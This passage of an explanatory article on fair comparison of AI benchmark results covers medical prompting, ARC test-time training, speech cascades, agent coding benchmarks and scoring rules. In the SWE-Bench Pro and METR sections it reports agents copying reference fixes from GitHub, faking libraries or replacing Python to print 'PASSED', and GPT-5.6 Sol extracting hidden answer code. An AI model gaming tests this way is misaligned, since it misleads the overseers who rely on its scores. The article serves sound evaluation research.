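| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.2% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 scored below Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine tests in the study. With Medprompt, it scored higher on eight and tied on professional medicine. Some of those leads were tiny, such as one question out of 500 on PubMedQA, but on MedQA GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2.

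GPT-4 with Medprompt, a prompted general system, beat Med-PaLM 2, a fine-tuned specialised one. The two systems were built on different base models, and GPT-4 may have been the stronger one, so the result doesn't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning. Testing that would require a fine-tuned GPT-4, or Medprompt running on the model underneath Med-PaLM 2, and the study includes neither.

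The Med-PaLM 2 scores also came from its developers' own papers, which reported the best of several prompting strategies for each test, whereas Nori and colleagues used one strategy throughout. Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 model calls per question, compared with five for Medprompt, and its fine-tuning data included parts of these benchmarks. These differences should all have helped Med-PaLM 2, so they don't explain why it scored lower, but a better base model behind Medprompt could.

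Med-PaLM 2's prompts used reasoning examples that clinicians had written. When Nori and colleagues gave those examples to GPT-4, it scored 83.8% on MedQA, compared with 86.9% with examples it had written itself. Both runs used five fixed examples and no voting. One of the paper's explanations is that GPT-4's own examples suit its strengths better. If so, a prompt tuned for one model may understate another's performance.

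It's debatable whether Medprompt counts as "no special training". The method contains nothing specific to medicine, and it raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over plain questions on tests in nursing, law, philosophy and other subjects, about the same as its 7.1-point gain on the medical tests. But it needs solved questions from the same benchmark. Med-PaLM 2 was fine-tuned on such questions, while GPT-4 received them in its context. In the notation of the first section, Medprompt changes $C_h$ but not $\pi_m$, yet both systems used the benchmark's training data.

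### Are specialised models still worth building?

A follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), describes how early language models were small enough that training on medical text gave them a clear advantage, whereas newer and larger general models can do better on medical questions without it. OpenAI's o1 model can also spend more computation on a hard question without an external program to make it reason or take a vote among its answers.

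Specialised models may keep their advantage longer where general ones have had little relevant data. *Ti-Audio* (2026) presents a model for Tibetan speech in several dialects. The model clearly beat Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash at translating spoken Tibetan, with a top score of 22.05. But when the input was text, Gemini scored higher than Ti-Audio, at 25.99. Gemini's weakness was therefore probably in understanding Tibetan speech, not in translating Tibetan. Having Gemini translate transcripts from a specialised speech recogniser might work better than using either model alone.

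A "general" model may also have had more training for a test than anyone outside the company knows. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduces a finding from the MaxxBench benchmark that frontier models' high scores on familiar tasks drop sharply after slight changes to the requirements or the starting code. In a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked but the instructions never mentioned. The model could have seen the test, or it could have learned the ranges from harmony textbooks, where they are fairly standard. The drop in scores is better evidence, although training on similar tasks could cause it as well as training on leaked ones.

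### A model that trains during the test

The winner of the ARC Prize 2025 competition is a hard case for any distinction between a model and its pipeline. The competition used ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles, unlike the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed.

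*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per task. The team used a model with about 4 billion parameters, a large amount of synthetic training data, and *test-time training*. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes the usual method for such entries, in which a team trains a network on ARC puzzles before the competition. During the competition, the program trains the network further on the example pairs from the unseen puzzles, then predicts the missing grids. Entries must do this offline on four L4 graphics processors, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

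If $D_x$ stands for the example pairs in puzzle $x$, a program that trains separately on each puzzle produces a new model for it:

$$m_x = \text{Train}(m, D_x)$$

The harness does the fine-tuning, so the network that answers the puzzle is $\pi_{m_x}$, not the $\pi_m$ that the team submitted. A rule that assigns training to the model and everything else to the harness therefore no longer gives a clear answer.

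Test-time training on the example pairs seems fair, since they are part of the question and every solver receives them. A large language model reads them in its context, while NVARC's program uses them to adjust its model's weights. The earlier training on synthetic puzzles is more clearly specialised. But developers of general models may also train on such puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues warn that frontier models' dependence on what they have already learned creates new forms of contamination.

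Gemini 3 Pro is the closest comparison among general models, and it scored 31% at $0.81 per task in late 2025. A harness from the company Poetiq raised that to 54% at $31 per task by repeatedly generating and improving solutions. NVARC's result came from the private puzzles, which no outside company has seen. Gemini's score presumably came from the semi-private set, like the official scores on ARC-AGI-3.

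Each set has 120 puzzles. If each puzzle counts as a pass or a fail, the 7-point gap between 24% and 31% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, even if the two sets are equally hard. The scores therefore don't establish that Gemini 3 Pro was better at these puzzles than NVARC's much cheaper system.

NVARC's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can reason almost as well as Gemini, because specialisation can make a network's puzzle score a poor guide to its other abilities. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 45% on the older ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle, reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Researchers would need to test NVARC's starting model without the puzzle training to find out how much of its score came from specialisation. Applying the same training to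 Gemini would also be informative, but only Google has the weights.

### When the older architecture had less tuning

Claims about architecture face a similar problem, because the inventors of a new design usually spend more time tuning it than tuning the old one. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) is the classic demonstration. At the time, researchers had claimed that several newer designs beat the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a language-model architecture from 1997.

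Melis and colleagues tuned each architecture with the same automatic search over *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. One search took about 1,500 trials. The results below are perplexities on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Best earlier result near 25 million parameters | Result after the search, 24 million parameters |
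|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its perplexity fell by 10.7, compared with 3.2 for the highway network and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues estimate that a gap of 1.0 is larger than the noise on this dataset, so even the LSTM's small lead over NAS is probably real. The LSTM also did best on a second dataset, but on a third it tied with the highway network.

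Melis and colleagues admit that their setup might somehow favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, leaving less room to improve. They equalised the search for good settings, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised training data. Both methods give every system the same opportunity to do well, although the systems themselves still differ.

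### Speech: one model or two?

Speech systems are a current example. In a *cascade*, a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a language model. A *speech language model* takes in the audio directly. It can in principle use tone of voice and emphasis, which a transcript loses, and it doesn't rely on a transcript that may be wrong. A cascade is easier to build and can use any text model.

Testing a cascade product against a speech model also compares the language models inside them. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) therefore built a cascade for each open-weight speech model from the Whisper recogniser and the same language model that the speech model contains, such as Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox.

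Billa measured how often two systems gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the systems agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On CommonsenseQA, a set of spoken questions about everyday facts, Ultravox had a kappa of 0.65 with a cascade that used a different language model and 0.78 with its matched cascade. On a news classification task, when Ultravox and its matched cascade both got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Most of those shared errors occurred even though the transcript was correct, so they came from the language model.

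Matching the language models can also change conclusions about accuracy. Ultravox scored 70.5% on CommonsenseQA, and a cascade with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3%. Ultravox's error rate didn't differ significantly from that of its matched cascade, so the 8.8-point gap came mostly from the better language model, not the cascade design.

Billa's broader claim is that cascades match or exceed every open-weight speech model on tasks where a transcript is enough. However, the main accuracy results use the Qwen2.5-7B cascade instead of the matched ones, so they contain the confound Billa warns about. They also include an exception to the claim that cascades win on tasks involving tone of voice. On sarcasm detection, Phi-4-Multimodal scored 61.0%, slightly above the cascade's 60.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't open-weight, scored 68.1%.

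Background noise made the speech models perform worse relative to the cascade. When other voices were as loud as the speaker's, Gemini's accuracy at classifying film reviews by sentiment fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the cascade's fell from 88.4% to 85.8%.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, found nearly the opposite. Their systems had to turn spoken requests, mostly to smart-home devices, into structured commands. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model, with a cascade of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size, and fine-tuned both on the same written examples. These are the results for the larger models, with the speech model first in each pair:

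| Test | Correct transcript supplied | Clean speech | Noise as loud as the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, exact match | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 98.3 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| SLURP, intent accuracy | 91.6 / 91.2 | 86.0 / 82.0 | 33.3 / 26.1 |
| SLURP, SLU-F1 (a score for details) | 84.9 / 86.0 | 73.8 / 70.2 | 31.2 / 30.0 |
| In-house commands, exact match | 94.4 / 93.9 | 90.2 / 89.7 | 55.3 / 44.8 |

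The first column of results is a control, because both systems received the correct transcript as text. They scored nearly the same, so the language models were well matched and the gaps in the other columns probably came from how the systems handled audio. In one case, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and its language model generated a command to deactivate feet. The speech model got the user's command right but made other mistakes, such as selecting rock when the user wanted rap.

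The smaller speech model's advantage over its cascade was less consistent. The cascade did better on SLURP's detailed score at every noise level and on the in-house commands in clean or mildly noisy conditions.

Both studies used the same recogniser, Whisper large-v3, and background voices from the same collection. Their conclusions may differ because of the tasks. A news item can still be understood with one word wrong, but a two-word command often can't. Choi and colleagues also used a newer speech model and fine-tuned it for the task, whereas Billa tested models without task-specific training. The language model in Choi and colleagues' cascade was trained only on correct text, so it wasn't trained to correct Whisper's mistakes. Choi and colleagues also tested only one family of models, with one training run for each model. Neither study can establish which architecture is better in general,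 but both give much better evidence about their own models and tasks than a comparison of unmatched products could.

Sometimes researchers can't compare two architectures on the same language model because the matched system doesn't exist. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated employee. A cascade using one of Anthropic's Sonnet models stayed in character better than Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic 2, according to all four language models that judged the conversations. The cascade kept its lead when the researchers replaced Sonnet with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and they attributed the lead to the cascaded architecture. The swap shows that the cascade didn't need Sonnet, but Haiku may still be better at playing a role than the language model inside Nova Sonic 2. Testing that would require a cascade built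 on Nova Sonic 2's language model.

### From formal proofs to natural language

People often attribute the improvement in Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, to a change in architecture. In 2024, the company entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search through possible steps in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every proof, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. In 2025, a version of the general Gemini model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and scored higher.

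Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, give enough detail to compare the conditions:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 (four of six problems) | 35 of 42 (five of six problems) |
| Translation | people put the problems into formal language | none |
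| Time | from minutes to three days per problem | within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Grading | two prominent mathematicians, using the Olympiad's rules | the Olympiad's own coordinators |
| Preparation | AlphaProof practised on millions of formal problems and kept training during the contest | extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and hints on Olympiad problems |

The two scores also come from different problems, and they differ by only 7 points, the value of one problem. Students get two 4.5-hour sessions every year, but the difficulty of the problems changes, so even equally good systems could score 7 points apart. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems in 2024. Both problems it missed were in combinatorics, so the score of a system like this depends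 a lot on the mix of topics.

The 2025 system was also less "native" than its description as a general model suggests. It explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, and Google DeepMind had trained and prompted it specially for mathematics. The organisers confirmed that the submitted proofs were correct, but they didn't review the model or the process that produced them.

The change from 2024 to 2025 is still impressive. The later system needed no human translation and took hours instead of days. But the scores don't show that reasoning in natural language is better than formal proof, because the underlying models and their training also changed. In 2024, Google DeepMind also tried a natural-language system based on Gemini on that year's problems. Its score would have been a much better comparison, but the company said only that the results "showed great promise".

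### Separating the effects in Study A

Researchers who build a pipeline can separate some of these effects with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system to see how the score changes. Suppose Study A had tested its small model with and without fine-tuning, and with and without the retrieval and voting, on the same 500 questions. "Plain" means one answer per question without tools, as in Study B.

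| Small model | Plain | In the pipeline | Gain from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62% | 72% | +10 |
| Fine-tuned | 74% | 81% | +7 |
| Gain from fine-tuning | +12 | +9 | |

The full system scores 19 points more than the plain base model. How much of that gain is attributed to fine-tuning depends on which component the researchers add first. If they fine-tune the model first, fine-tuning adds 12 points and the pipeline adds 7. If they add the pipeline first, it adds 10 points and fine-tuning adds 9.

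Averaging over both orders gives 10.5 points for fine-tuning and 8.5 for the pipeline, for a total of 19. These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. Nori and colleagues recommend this method in principle for Medprompt, but they added its components in a single order because the number of combinations grows so fast. They credit 3.4 points to the written-out reasoning and 2.2 each to the examples and the voting, and call these numbers approximate.

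The two orders disagree because the gains overlap. If fine-tuning and the pipeline worked independently, the full system would score 62 + 12 + 10 = 84%. It scores 81%, so the interaction is:

$$81 - 74 - 72 + 62 = -3$$

An overlap would make sense if some of the facts the model learned in training were also in the documents the search step retrieves. If fine-tuning had mainly fitted the model to this pipeline, the interaction should be positive, because the model would benefit most from its training inside the pipeline. The model's 12-point gain outside the pipeline counts against that explanation, but it is still unclear whether the model learned new facts or only the answer format. Asking the same questions in a different format would help to distinguish the two.

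The −3 is weak evidence of an interaction. If the four scores had independent errors, its 95% margin of error would be about 7.8 points. The margin could be narrower because all four versions answered the same questions, but calculating it would require the results for each question. Part of the interaction also comes from measuring the gains in percentage points. The pipeline raises the log-odds of a correct answer by nearly the same amount for both models, 0.45 for the base model and 0.40 for the fine-tuned one.

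The table also treats the pipeline as a single component. Testing retrieval and voting separately would require eight versions of the system instead of four, and each additional component would double the number again.

### The missing cell

Study B adds a row to the table, but it fills only one of the cells:

| Model | Plain | In Study A's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 62% | 72% |
| Small, fine-tuned | 74% | 81% |
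| Large, general-purpose | 76% | not tested |

In the ablation, the fine-tuned small model scores 2 points below the large one without the pipeline. The pipeline adds 7 points, which gives Study A its 5-point lead. So the lead doesn't show that fine-tuning made the small model better than the large one. The evidence that the small model is worse is also weak, because the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.4 points and the two studies drew different questions.

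Claiming that the small model is better than Study B's large model when both have retrieval and voting requires knowing the large model's score in the pipeline. The large model would have to gain 5 points to reach 81%. It would score 83% if it gained as many points as the fine-tuned small model did, and 86% if it gained 10 points, as the base model did. If its log-odds, rather than its percentage score, rose by as much as either model's did, it would score about 83% in both cases.

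These projections assume that the pipeline helps the large model about as much as it helps the small one. Retrieval would add little if the large model already knows what the documents contain, and voting would add little if it makes the same mistake in all five answers. The large model might also make better use of a long document and gain more than the small one. In the harness experiments, models differed enough in this way that the missing score can't safely be estimated from the others.

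Supporting a claim about the value of fine-tuning for large models would require another row, with results for the large model after the same training. But the comparison inside the pipeline requires only one more test. Study B's team could run the test with about 2,500 model calls if Study A's developers shared their document index and voting code.

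## Differences in tasks, attempts, budgets and scoring

Suppose Study B's team runs its large model in Study A's pipeline and gets 83%. That score fills the empty cell only if the team also used Study A's questions and its rules on time, attempts and scoring, because the same system can get very different scores under different protocols.

### A benchmark that changed but kept its name

Each task in SWE-Bench Pro comes from a real software project and has a written instruction and hidden tests that check the agent's changes to the code. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks for V2, their second version of the benchmark. They repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, which together make up 66% of the public tasks. The released V2 has 642 tasks.

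In 228 of the repaired tasks, the fault was in the grading software or the environment. In another 119, the hidden tests required something that was not in the instruction. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. Two test agents reported an application as "Sample.app", as the instruction implied, but the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample". The engineers added the missing detail to the instruction and did not change the test. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task, then had to solve the revised one from its text.

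Unstated requirements in the old tasks made correct solutions fail, and weak tests let incomplete ones pass. Because these faults distorted scores in both directions, no fixed correction can convert an old score into a V2 score. A system that scored 80% on the old tasks and 85% on V2 may not have improved.

Regrading old solutions can correct some earlier results. The old grading software failed 44 runs by two models because it couldn't install the hidden tests over a file the agent had edited. Those same solutions can pass under the new software. But when a task's instructions change, an agent might build something different, so it has to attempt the task again. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Of the 18 that no system had solved in the old version, every frontier system now solves 15.

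FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar overhaul in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the original problems, corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' rankings stayed similar but their scores rose across the board. Comparing an old score with a new one would therefore exaggerate progress.

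A test can also change without a new version number. In BrowseComp, agents must find facts on the live web. Zhu and colleagues describe a later project that saved copies of the web pages and found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. The date of the run is therefore part of the protocol for such a test.

### Looking up the answer

The projects in SWE-Bench Pro are public, so their fixes are on the code-sharing site GitHub. During the review, a frontier model with access to GitHub copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task test.

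Some of the 114 may have failed the second time through bad luck, but luck should turn failures into passes about as often as it turns passes into failures. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, so luck can explain very little of the change.

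V2 therefore uses a *locked protocol*. While the agent works, its sandbox (an isolated computer) can connect only to the model's API. Web tools that the harness would run outside the sandbox are disabled, and the agent's copy of the project has no history containing the fix. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness saves its changes as a patch (a list of edits to the code). It then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the environment, called a clean container, and runs the hidden tests there.

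The clean container matters because the original harness ran the tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues show that a script could get full marks there without editing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Some real agents that couldn't download a software library made a fake one outside the patch, so their solutions passed in the sandbox but failed in the clean container. Regrading would not remove a fake inside the patch, so the researchers also audit the patches.

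On V2's tasks, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in only 25 of 642 runs, so giving two models the same open network may favour the one that copies more often.

Blocking internet access during a test doesn't remove solutions that a model memorised in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, lists solutions found outside its protocol separately and doesn't count them towards any model's score. Epoch AI warns that later models may train on those solutions once they are public. Solving the same problems would then be weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

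### Why V2's table ranks systems

All the results in V2's main table come from the same tasks under the locked protocol, but not from the same harness:

| Harness | Model and reasoning effort | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1, high | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5, xhigh | 93.2% | 88.2% |
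| Codex | GPT-6 Astra, high | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra, xhigh | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| mini-swe-agent | Kimi K3, max | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| mini-swe-agent | GLM-5.3, max | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| mini-swe-agent | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| mini-swe-agent | Inkling, xhigh | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 87.2% | 52.9% |

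Kimi K3 finished only four tasks ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and the two models ran with different harnesses and effort settings. Changing the harness moved Inkling's score by up to 7.5 points, so a four-task lead is no evidence that Kimi is the better model. Dan and colleagues therefore report results per system.

Results from the same harness allow a closer comparison of the models themselves. For example, Sol beat Terra when both ran in Codex at the same effort. Haiku ranked below Sonnet, but that result is harder to interpret because Haiku ran in mini-swe-agent, while the other three Claude models ran in Anthropic's own harness.

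The choice of tasks also affects how far apart two systems look. Astra and Gemini differ by 2 points on the full set and by 31 on the hard tasks. Both gaps are correct, but a paper that reports only the first gives a very different impression from one that reports only the second.

### One attempt or several

Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of solving a task in one attempt. The chance that it fails is $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is:

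$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a system has a 40% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts is $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%. The same system could therefore score 40% in a paper that allows one attempt and 92% in a paper that counts any success in five.

The 92% figure depends on a perfect checker that picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. On a coding benchmark, the hidden tests can do that. A customer with five patches and no such tests would need another way to choose, and if she chose at random, her success rate would fall back to 40%.

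Attempts are independent only if each one starts afresh. The second attempt may have a better chance if it can read the error messages from the first. A faulty server that interrupts all five attempts will also make them fail together.

Even with independent attempts, the formula applies to one task at a time. Using a benchmark's average score as $p$ overestimates the success rate over several attempts unless every task is equally hard for the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas the formula with $p = 0.559$ predicts 96% within four.

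The real figures make sense if Sol had almost no chance of solving some tasks. If it could never solve 31% of the tasks and had an 81% chance per attempt on each of the rest, it would score about 56% with one attempt and 69% with four. The true pattern is surely less tidy, but this example shows why extra attempts soon stop helping.

In a smaller example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, one in the web app and one in Epoch AI's usual harness. Across both runs, it solved eight different problems, or 17%, while the formula would have predicted 23%.

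Majority voting also uses several answers, but it has no checker. On a question with two possible answers, three independent votes give the right result if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

When a question has two options, taking the majority of three independent answers raises a 0.7 chance of being right to 0.78 but lowers a 0.4 chance to 0.35. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of question, voting would raise the average score only from 55% to 57%. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, so voting can help even when a single answer has less than a 0.5 chance of being right, as long as the wrong answers are spread out.

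Study A's vote counts as one attempt, and the extra answers count toward its budget. Giving Study B's model five attempts and accepting any correct answer would not be a fair match, because the scorer would use the answer key to find a correct answer among the five, while Study A's vote has to select one without the key.

Researchers can also benefit from repeated tries by publishing only the best score. OpenAI states that it reports the highest score achieved at any effort level. If six effort levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average. A competitor's score wouldn't be inflated in this way if it ran its model at only one setting.

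### Equal cost, tokens or time

A fair budget could mean equal money, text, time or actions, and the choice can change how systems rank. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several applications. At each step, the agent looks at the screen and acts, and some systems can batch several actions into one step.

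| System | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | $72.4 | 224,000 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | $33.6 | 150,000 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | $25.5 | 37,100 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | $35.8 | 150,500 | 318 |

At about 37,000 output tokens per task, GPT-5.5 did better than any of the Claude models. It took almost as many steps as Opus 4.8, which completed more tasks. Opus 4.7 used four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but cost only about a third more. A reader concerned with token use might choose GPT-5.5, while one concerned with cost might think Opus 4.7's extra 5 points are worth $8 a task.

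These are average amounts under a limit of 500 steps, so they don't show how each system would do with a lower limit. At a smaller budget, which Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) labels as 150 steps, the Snorkel AI leaderboard reports 13% for GPT-5.5 and 4.6% for Opus 4.7 with one action per step. At 500 steps, Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by one task. The 150-step limit was much tighter for Opus 4.7 because GPT-5.5 could fit several actions into each step.

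Every unit for measuring budgets has drawbacks. Prices change, different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and running time depends on how busy the servers are, though it still matters to users. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, with running times estimated by simulation. If both had to stop after 40 minutes, the gap in scores would probably be wider.

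V2 gave each system 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit in 78 runs, but 65 of those passed. If the other 13 had passed with more time, Gemini would have scored 96.9%, level with Astra.

Cutting a long run short can give a different result from running with a smaller budget. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI tells the model in the prompt that it has 1,000,000 tokens and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A model told it has only 100,000 might choose a quicker approach from the start.

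Budgets and tasks sometimes change together. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, gave systems a week in its first round and 24 hours in its second, according to Harvard FAS. The organisers also raised the maximum length of the human solutions from five pages to eight. A lower score in the second round could therefore come from harder problems or less time, even if the models had improved.

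### The same runs under different marking

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

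METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways from the same attempts, changing only how it scored cheating. Its usual rule, which marks cheating attempts as failures, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The estimates are so sensitive partly because there are few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

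The scoring rule can also change a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under the usual rule but far above it if cheating counts as success. Even Sol's lower rank under the usual rule is uncertain, because its interval extends to 40 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

None of the rules is right for every purpose. Marking cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work Sol didn't do. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the tasks on which Sol cheated were much like the rest.

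OSWorld 2.0 shows how partial credit can inflate a comparison. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Let $s_x$ be the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task $x$, and $n$ the number of tasks. Then:

$$\text{partial score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_x \qquad\qquad \text{binary score}=\frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_x=1}{n}$$

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

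Astra's 72.6% is a partial score and Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a binary one, so they don't show that Astra is three and a half times as good. The same Opus 4.8 run had a partial score of 54.8%, so the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between them. The remaining 18 points can't be attributed to the models alone, because Astra's score comes from a later release of the benchmark and only from tasks that work without internet access.

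Opus 5 is a better match for Astra. OpenAI lists it at 70.2% on the same release, offline tasks and scoring rule, which leaves Astra only 2.4 points ahead. Even there, OpenAI notes that it used scores from the official settings rather than from a version in one of Anthropic's reports that had modified tasks and grading.

Astra's partial score can't be converted into a binary one without results for each task. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 5's binary score on the 82 offline tasks as 34.72%, about half its partial score. In XLANG Lab's experiment, GPT-5.5's binary score was about a quarter of its partial score. Applying these ratios to Astra would put its binary score anywhere from 19% to 36%.

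The same table in *RSIAgent* appears to mix results from different task sets. Its column for the 82 offline tasks gives Opus 4.8 a partial score of 54.80% and a binary score of 20.60%. These scores exactly match XLANG Lab's results for all 108 tasks, so they were probably copied from the full benchmark.

Partial and binary scores can also rank systems differently. In XLANG Lab's results, GPT-5.5 and the batched Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial score, at 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7's completion rate is 5 percentage points higher. Which score is more useful depends on whether partly finished work, such as a half-finished expense claim, has any value to the user.

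### When the grade is wrong

A sensible scoring rule can still give wrong results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

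The audit found that 15.3% of the failures were wrongly scored as failures, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected a valid result, such as a correct list of five book recommendations. In another seven, the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The first kind of error can be fixed with just a better grader, but a broken task has to be repaired and run again. The rates also varied by benchmark, from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to five of 23 on WebArena. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they can't say how many recorded successes were wrong.

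Successes wrongly recorded as failures tend to lower weak systems' scores by more percentage points. If one in ten of every system's recorded failures were really a success, a score of 20% should be 28%, while a score of 80% should be 82%. But strong systems may not have the same error rate as weak ones. Dan and colleagues observe that as agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from faults in the tasks.

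Testers also need a rule for runs that fail for technical reasons. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. For its public results, it normally removes all such errors before reporting a score. Both policies are reasonable, but the first also measures the host's reliability.

### What to match, in order

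*Rescoring* applies a new rule to saved results, while a *rerun* makes the system try the tasks again. Rescoring takes much less compute, but a published average isn't enough to do it. Checking the tasks first makes sense, because matching the scoring rule achieves little if the systems answered different questions.

1. Tasks and version. If both studies published results for each task, compare the systems on the tasks that stayed the same. Reworded or broken tasks need a rerun. Studies A and B drew different questions, so one team would have to run its system on the other's 500.
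2. Permissions. If only one system could look up answers, run it again without access. Removing the runs in which it copied an answer doesn't show how it would have done without copying.
3. Attempts. A study that recorded five attempts per task can calculate a single-attempt score by averaging them. A study that made only one attempt has to run more, since the formula can't recover the missing results from an average.
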